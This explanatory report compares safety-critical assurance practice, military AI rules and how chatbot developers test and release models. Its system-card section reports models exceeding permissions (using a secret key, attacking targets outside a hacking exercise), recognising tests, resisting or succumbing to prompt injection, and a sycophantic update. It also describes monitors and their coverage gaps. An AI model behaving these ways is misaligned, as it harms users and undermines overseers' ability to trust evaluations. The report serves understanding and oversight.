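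In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern to state officials, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's AI office declined to suspend the pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the office's finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that admitting a company to the programme does not endorse its technology. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, which remains unresolved.

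### When a past record counts

Manufacturers often want to reuse a component that has worked well for years but was not developed to the relevant standard. IEC 61508 allows this if the component is "proven in use", and ISO 26262 has a similar rule with the same name. DO-178C lets applicants for certification submit "product service history". The details vary, but an assessor will want to know roughly the same things under each standard.

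The first is whether the old and new components are the same version. If the manufacturer changed the software during the period, the earlier hours count only if someone analyses each change and shows that it doesn't affect safety. Two systems that share only a method fail this test, so the service history of a chatbot, or of another manufacturer's detector, can't count as evidence for a car's pedestrian detector.

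The configuration must also match, including the settings, the hardware and the other parts the component relies on. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, moving an unchanged neural network to a different onboard computer requires a new analysis, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

The new system's operating conditions must be the same as the old one's, or sufficiently close. Even millions of hours of operation provide little evidence if they were spent on functions that the new system won't use. A 2002 FAA handbook on service history therefore gives engineers questions to work through about how, where and for how long the software ran.

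Finally, the record must come from a reporting system that would have caught failures. Otherwise, an absence of reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was checking. ISO 26262 counts incidents that were reported to the manufacturer and could have led to a hazard. Its strictest level requires about 1.2 billion hours without such an incident. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would accumulate that in three years, so the rule is usable for mass-produced parts. However, 1.2 billion hours gives only 70% confidence that the target rate has been met, and the 95% used earlier would require about 3 billion.

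IEC 61508 also requires the component to have a clearly restricted and specified function. Without one, an assessor can't tell which operating hours are relevant or what counts as a failure.

### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 was lost because of software reused from Ariane 4, part of which aligned the guidance system before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had left this part running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

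One calculation converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but they left this one unprotected to save computing time because Ariane 4 could not produce such a number. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number exceeded the limit and the guidance computer shut down.

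The backup computer had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software on the same data. The main guidance computer then sent an error message. The flight computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket broke up.

This version of the software had a record of success on Ariane 4, and reports of failures there would have been reliable. Only the operating conditions had changed. The inquiry board found that the guidance system's requirements did not include Ariane 5's flight path. When engineers later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way, so simulating the planned flight path before launch would very probably have exposed the problem.

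The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from earlier models. One of these, the Therac-20, had separate hardware circuits that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died.

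In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the setting to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software registered only part of the change. The machine fired a beam at the strength it used for X-rays, but without the metal target that normally stands in the path of a beam that strong.

After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same bug in the Therac-20. Students learning to use the machine there had often triggered it, but hardware circuits had cut off the beam, and people noticed only blown fuses. The Therac-25 reused the software without those circuits, so the bug was no longer harmless.

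AECL drew the wrong conclusion from the software's good record. In its safety analysis, it assumed that testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. Failure reporting was also poor. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous year.

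### A chatbot with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and a hospital wants to build its model into a tool that answers pharmacists' questions about drug doses. The tool would run the same model as the chatbot, the most favourable case for reusing evidence. The chatbot's record would do well on quantity and badly on most other conditions:

| Condition | Does the chatbot's record meet it? |
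|---|---|
| Long and varied use | Yes, by a huge margin |
| Same version | Only if the hospital can use a fixed version that the public also used |
| Same configuration | No, if the hospital changes the instructions, filters or data sources |
| Similar operating conditions | Only for the small share of messages that resemble pharmacists' questions |
| Reliable failure reports | Yes for outages, no for wrong answers |
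| Restricted, specified function | No |

A widely used chatbot can supply a lot of relevant evidence. If a billion users each send 20 messages a week and one message in a million resembles a pharmacist's question, the chatbot answers 20,000 relevant questions a week. Three thousand correct answers in a row would support the claim that its error rate on such questions is below one in 1,000.

But nobody has checked those 20,000 answers. If 2% of them are wrong and users report one wrong answer in 500, the company would receive, on average, less than one report a week about 400 weekly errors. Users can't report errors they don't notice, and someone who takes a slightly wrong dose may never connect the result with the chatbot. The company's own computers do log outages, so the record could be good evidence that the tool will be available when a pharmacist needs it.

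Users also protect themselves from errors, much as the fuses protected the Therac-20's patients. Someone who gets an absurd answer about a dose may simply look up the dose elsewhere, leaving the error unrecorded. Connecting the model directly to a hospital infusion pump removes that protection.

The hospital could get better evidence itself. It could put a random sample of its own questions to the exact version it planned to install, with the same settings, and a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each answer could check 3,000 in 100 hours. If the company then replaced the model, the hospital would have to repeat at least some of this work. A plan of the kind the FDA accepts could specify in advance how much of it to repeat.

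## How armed forces assure AI

Armed forces want weapons that are safe for their own side and for civilians but dangerous to an enemy. Military engineers follow much the same steps as those in civil industries, from hazard analysis to change control, but work to their own standards. The United States and Britain have also written rules specifically for AI. The American rules are much stricter for weapons than for software that helps people decide what to attack.

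### Classifying software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), uses a grid of severity and probability to assess risk. The grid works well for a part such as a valve, whose failure rate engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves. Historical data can't supply the probability that a software function will fail, so for software the standard also requires engineers to consider how much control the software has over a hazard. Slides from a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, divide this work into four steps.

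A gun that protects an airbase from drones might use a neural network to classify each approaching object from radar and camera data. The team assessing the gun starts with the hazard that the network might label a friendly helicopter as a drone and the gun might shoot it down. This could kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic.

The team then assesses how much control the network has, which depends on the design of the rest of the gun. Control and severity together give a criticality index from 1 (the strictest) to 5 (no effect on safety). The index sets the "level of rigour", meaning the analysis and testing the team must do. Finally, the team checks whether it has done that work and records a risk if it hasn't.

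| What the network does | Control category | Index | Required work, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, and nothing can intervene in time | Autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Fires, but independent safety mechanisms have time to stop it | Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same | High |
| Proposes a shot that an operator must complete, with several independent safeguards | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
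| Gives an operator information to consider | Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture | Medium |

If the worst outcome were an injury that cost someone a few days' work, the index in the first two rows would be 3.

Suppose the team chooses the third design, in which an operator has to pull the trigger, the gun cannot point at the helicopters' usual routes, and a separate receiver checks for a friendly transponder. The team can analyse the design of the trigger and the receiver in the normal way. The network is harder to analyse because, like a car's pedestrian detector, it has no low-level requirements to check. If the team can't complete the analysis, it records a Serious risk.

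A project can continue with a Serious risk, but the level of risk determines who must accept it. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. A more senior programme executive officer must accept Serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the service must accept High ones. Representatives of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree to any Serious or High risk.

The bottom row requires the least analysis because a person considers the information before acting. This is reasonable only if that person catches the model's errors, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this.

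The standard's method predates modern AI, and engineers have begun to adapt it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 update as the current version, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons within the same process. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) describes the US Army's work to extend risk assessment to AI in mission software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) mentions a version for large language models. Its developers had to define new severity categories because the existing ones didn't cover the harms they expected.

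### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Some U.S. weapons also need approval under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

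Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The first time, they check that the design limits where and for how long the weapon can attack, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the developers have a plan for realistic tests. The second time, they check the test results, operator training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

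The directive allows several exemptions from senior review. The airbase gun would not need that review even if it fired by itself, as long as an operator could stop it, because it defends an occupied base against sudden attacks by drones, not people. It would still need rigorous testing. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

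The directive limits the reuse of evidence. An earlier approval doesn't cover a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved. These conditions resemble the civil rules for components that are "proven in use", although civil engineers rarely have to consider changes in an opponent's tactics.

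Unlike the civil standards, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". A single limit would make little sense for weapons as different as a torpedo and an anti-drone jammer, but unless each weapon has its own limit, people outside the review can't tell how strict it was.

### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

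In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). He also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

As of early December, the 2023 text of the directive appeared to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators could know about changes that the public doesn't.

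It is therefore too early to say what the revision changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's own statements show some of this confusion. An official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further operator input.

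### Britain's rules for AI in defence

British rules cover AI in general, not only in weapons. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to systems ranging from object detectors in surveillance aircraft to language models in personnel departments. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have suitable assurance. The board of each part must also send the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

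Every project needs an ethical risk assessment, which combines the likelihood and impact of possible harms. The part of the ministry that runs a project can approve it if the risk is minor or moderate, while the most serious cases go to the second most senior civil servant or a minister. The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, which could make some projects look safer than they are. For example, a team that relies on an analyst to catch a model's errors can give its project a low rating without measuring how many errors the analyst catches.

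JSP 936 also requires teams to define the conditions in which the AI will operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If AI replaces a person or older software, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. A team that buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle must identify how military use differs from the use it was designed for, and test how much worse the AI performs as a result. The team can therefore start from a good civilian record but cannot rely on it alone.

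The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, gave more specific advice in October 2025. Its notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), covers AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It identifies the same difficulty with low-level requirements that civil engineers have found, and states that the regulator can't currently be prescriptive about resolving it "without architectural mitigation". This means the regulator can't give developers a list of tests that would make a neural network acceptable by itself. Developers should design the rest of the aircraft so that less depends on the network, for example by adding a conventional safety monitor that limits what the network can do.

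The notice recommends that early projects train a network on large, high-quality datasets and then fix its weights before installing it. Systems that keep adapting in flight would be much harder to certify. It also recommends that developers assume the AI will sometimes behave anomalously and plan for this, because testers can't cover every foreseeable condition. When no suitable standard exists, developers can still argue that the aircraft is safe, using trials, analysis and continued monitoring for evidence to the contrary. The notice is guidance, which the regulator expects to change as the technology develops.

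### From the rules to actual programmes

In its cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence called the publication an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* records that every major part of the ministry has since nominated a responsible officer. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it indicates how the ministry expects developers to design AI and document their evidence.

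Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the remaining difficulties in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026). According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight problem areas, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, how to manage it, and how people and AI work together. They considered JSP 936 a sound foundation that still needs better methods and more capable organisations. They based these conclusions on the text of the rules, so their work shows where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

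*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, published in September 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, found that recent reforms had made British defence procurement faster but had not dealt with AI's particular features, such as changes in its behaviour after delivery. The ministry had not yet turned its monitoring duties into contract terms, and without them a supplier may have no obligation to provide the data that monitoring requires. The ministry could hire outside specialists to assess AI, but *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with both the supply of such services and the demand for them.

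American testers have more detailed guidance than they did a few years ago. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the DAU, the Pentagon's training university for acquisition staff, lists a new instruction on operational testing from December 2024 and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems from February 2025. But fewer people are available to enforce this guidance. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45 and to stop using contractors. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and expected the cuts to save over $300 million a year.

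Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether weapons have met the standards. The army, navy and air force still have their own testers, so the cuts reduce testing less than they weaken the independent check on it, though that check matters most when commanders are in a hurry.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and tells officials to regard moving too slowly as riskier than imperfect alignment. It aims to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Later measures continued in this direction. In November Hegseth issued guidance intended to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of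 recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported new deadlines for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Useful testing is possible within a 30-day target. In that time, a few analysts could check several thousand answers to a narrow set of intelligence questions, much as the hospital's pharmacist could for drug doses. But they would have to repeat the work for each new model, and 30 days is too short to build up a service record. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, aims to reconcile speed with rigour. Under the framework, teams state claims about a system and gather evidence for them throughout its life, instead of leaving all the assurance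 to the end.

### How war changes the evidence

The mix of situations that a system meets usually changes slowly in civil life, but in war the enemy chooses much of it. Suppose an army tests a tank detector against equal numbers of tanks with ten kinds of camouflage. The detector misses 5% of the tanks with each of nine kinds and 95% of those with the tenth, so its overall miss rate in the test is 14%. Once the enemy discovers which camouflage works, it will use that kind on every tank, and the miss rate will rise to 95%. In the formula for the overall failure rate, the enemy controls the shares tᵢ and will look for the situation with the highest failure rate qᵢ.

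Directive 3000.09 counts jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and malfunctions. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. Fast updates help against new decoys, but they leave less time to test each version. If an army retrains its detector every two weeks and can stage 200 realistic trials in that time, it can conclude only that a version that passes them all probably has a failure rate below 1.5%, and it then replaces that version with another.

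Realistic data are also scarce. A carmaker can record ordinary traffic every day, but an army at peace has few images of an enemy's newest vehicles in smoke and under fire. Exercises can use friendly vehicles in place of enemy ones, and simulators can supply some of the missing data, but neither will contain a tactic the enemy hasn't yet revealed.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep failures secret. If they published a report that a detector misses a certain decoy, an enemy could build that decoy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning from a failure or finding out how common it is. When a weapon has no publicly known failures, outsiders can't tell whether it rarely fails or its failures are classified. Civil rules for reusing a component depend on reliable failure reports, so the public record of a secret weapon can't support the use of the same model elsewhere. The armed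 force that owns the reports could still use them if it shares them between its units.

Not using a weapon can also lead to deaths. Directive 3000.09 specifies that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Suppose 100 drones attack a base each year, and each one that gets through kills one person on average. Gun crews stop 80. A new AI system would stop 90, but it has a 20% chance each year of shooting down a helicopter with ten people on board. The system would reduce expected deaths from 20 to 12 a year, so delaying it by a year for further testing would lead to eight more deaths on average.

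This calculation assumes that the system stops 90 drones. If it stops only 75 in combat, the expected number of deaths is 27, seven more than with the crews. A hundred realistic mock attacks, which might take a few weeks, would usually be enough to distinguish a system that stops 90% from one that stops 75%. They would provide almost no evidence about the rare helicopter accident. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger reason to skip long tests for rare accidents than to skip short tests of whether a weapon works.

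### The political argument and proposed laws

The main argument for moving quickly is that other countries will do so. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce. The Pentagon stresses that the operator and the chain of command remain responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, was not very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they have less reason to worry about harm they never hear about, such as the deaths of civilians whom a model wrongly identified as fighters.

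Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering for the revision. He fears that the Pentagon will change policy without thinking through the consequences, and he argues that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. More testing would not answer the second objection, which applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

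The Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill would put some limits on military AI into law. According to a NOTUS report in June, before the bill had reached the Senate floor, it would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill doesn't explain in detail. The military would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. These disclosures would improve the evidence most, because legislators could compare a weapon's test results with its record in service.

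### Which rules apply to an analyst's chatbot?

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. If the software in a missile launcher finds possible targets and ranks them for an operator, the directive's testing requirements apply to it. If an analyst gets the same ranked list from a chatbot on a laptop and an officer enters it into the launcher, the requirements don't apply to the chatbot, even though the same mistake could kill the same people. The directive also didn't cover the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

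Other American rules could still apply. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for them. A general-purpose chatbot has no such uses until someone defines them, for example by letting analysts translate shipping documents with it but not identify cargo. Everyone who uses force must also obey the law of war, whatever software they consulted. That makes a person responsible for a wrongful attack, but that person may still not know how often the chatbot is wrong.

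MIL-STD-882E covers all kinds of software, but a company has to follow it only if its contract says so, and a contract for an ordinary chatbot subscription might not. If engineers applied the standard, they would probably classify the chatbot as "influential". Its criticality index would then be 3, because a wrong answer about a target could kill someone. At that level, the military would have to analyse the chatbot's requirements and architecture and test it in depth for safety.

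How the military buys software also affects assurance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined how the Pentagon's rules for buying software would apply to an imagined targeting programme. The core rules require a test strategy, but the AI-specific details, such as which measurements to use and how to describe the operating conditions, are mostly in separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A programme that follows both should be well covered, but an office chatbot that analysts gradually start using for targeting may never go through this process.

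Britain's JSP 936 explicitly covers decision-support tools. It warns that language models can produce credible errors that mislead operators, and it requires teams to label such tools as AI and to state when they have used AI to make a document. It also recommends, but does not require, that teams identify other sources of information an operator could consult. The rules exclude common office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the risk from its output is low. They therefore don't apply when an officer uses Copilot to tidy up minutes, but presumably do when the officer uses it to summarise reports about a possible target. Because this change in use involves no purchase or update, someone has to notice that the rules now apply.

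Chatbots that work as agents are even harder to assess. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collected 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents can violate. For example, a tester who replays a scenario may expect the system to take the same steps each time. An agent that chooses its own searches and tools may take different steps on every run, in which case one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

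## How chatbot developers test and release models, compared with safety-critical practice

When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new chatbot model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the process from training to release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and has since released a successor, GPT-6.2.

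### Training and capability benchmarks

OpenAI describes Astra's training data only briefly, as "diverse datasets" filtered partly to remove personal information. After training on these data, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. In aviation, EASA requires developers to show that training data represent a model's operating conditions. OpenAI could hardly do this for Astra, because people use it for almost anything.

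OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports capability benchmark scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Unless a user's office tasks resemble those in OSWorld, the second score doesn't show that Astra will fail about a quarter of them.

### What OpenAI claims about everyday reliability

OpenAI warns against reading most of the error rates in the card as rates in ordinary use. The main safety tests use conversations that earlier models handled badly, and the test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged an error. In the formula for the overall failure rate, such tests measure qᵢ for some hard classes of input but not tᵢ, the share of real conversations that fall into those classes.

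Tests of this kind can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each get 5% of all questions wrong, and half of the new model's errors are on questions the old one also gets wrong. On a test of only the old model's errors, the old model could score zero and the new one 50%, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. In one biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the requests and Astra 97.3%, but attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

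The health results are closer to a defined use. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. Graders award points for meeting a list of criteria, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers. OpenAI also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2. A hospital can't use this score to work out how often Astra would recommend a dangerous dose.

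A simulation of coding work produced the measure most like the failure rates that safety engineers use. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks that employees had given its coding agent, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases (about one in 1,600 tasks), such as using a secret key without permission. It flagged 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would leave Astra's rate uncertain between about one in 1,100 and one in 2,300.

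This figure has a clear denominator and a realistic mix of tasks. But it counts only misbehaviour that the monitor recognised, and another model simulated the responses of the tools Astra used. OpenAI also cautions that outside customers' work differs from its employees'. OpenAI compares Astra's rate with its predecessor's, not with a maximum that would have stopped the release. Its other claims about everyday reliability also lack a maximum failure rate, although a few concern a fairly specific use.

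### Red-teaming by OpenAI and others

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan tried a different set of attacks, up to 15 times per scenario, and estimated that at least one attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's figure counts single attacks, while Gray Swan's covers repeated attempts. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success from OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time.

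Outside testers also found misbehaviour that one of OpenAI's tests had not found. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran simulated hacking exercises that were difficult, but in these Astra appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. More explicit instructions reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the internet might be simulated, so it might behave better on the real one. OpenAI notes that a test with no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

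Models sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which weakens all this evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Older testing standards did not need to address this problem because an aircraft part can't recognise a test and behave better during it.

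### Thresholds for catastrophic misuse

OpenAI is much more specific about the risk that Astra could help someone cause a catastrophe. Its Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

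To check for High biological capability, OpenAI compared Astra with human experts on four tests. One test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about experiments that go wrong. Astra got 56% completely right, while an expert at about the 80th percentile gets 31%. OpenAI also calculated a score of 63% that counts Astra's refusals as correct, since a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Astra exceeded the High threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High. It stayed below all four thresholds for Critical. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

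Unlike thresholds in safety standards, these are set by how good a model is at something dangerous, so a more reliable model is more likely to cross them. Another difference is that crossing one leads to stronger safeguards instead of ruling out release. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with monitors, access restrictions and extra refusal training. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

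### Staged access, monitoring and updates

OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Some organisations can apply for fewer restrictions. With the access OpenAI gives approved cyber defenders, Astra completed 92% of requests for code demonstrating that a security flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Anthropic similarly offers the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's behaviour in public use is therefore incomplete evidence about Mythos.

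After release, a monitor examines Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can pause a conversation that looks seriously wrong. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one of its interfaces for software developers, and on another the monitor can raise an alert for some requests but can't pause them. The monitor looks for actions that the user did not authorise, which would not include giving the wrong dose to a pharmacist who asked for one.

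OpenAI made five releases in 11 weeks. They included two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September, an update to them on 7 October (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 on 17 November (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI repeats many of the same tests each time, which is a form of change control. A newer model can cross a threshold that its predecessor did not. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, a level that GPT-6 Astra had not reached. Even with OpenAI's repeated tests, a hospital that had spent 100 hours checking Astra's answers in September would have had a successor to check by mid-November.

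### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model, checked it for serious risks and gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. The automated results looked good and the users liked the update. Some of the staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It chose to launch the update and later called that the wrong decision.

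The A/B test was a poor check on this error because, like the new training signal, it rewarded whatever users liked. Users' preferences were therefore a common cause of the error and of the failure to catch it.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. People soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and by Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

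OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results were good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also admitted it had paid too little attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In safety engineering terms, the operational profile had changed and OpenAI had not updated its tests to match.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI released the update on 3 October and published the test results in the addendum on 27 October. An aircraft manufacturer would normally have to submit such evidence before the change entered service.

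### The law at the end of 2026

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly as voluntary commitments. Some of these commitments are becoming law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, but the law doesn't require them to show that the model is reliable in those uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

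The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also have one of several specified causes, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A wrong chatbot answer that leads to one patient's death would therefore not normally count as a critical safety incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activities, so the law offers little protection against errors in military use.

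New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but a company can easily comply with a framework that is vague.

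The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for their uses. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, so it is much broader than California's definition. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

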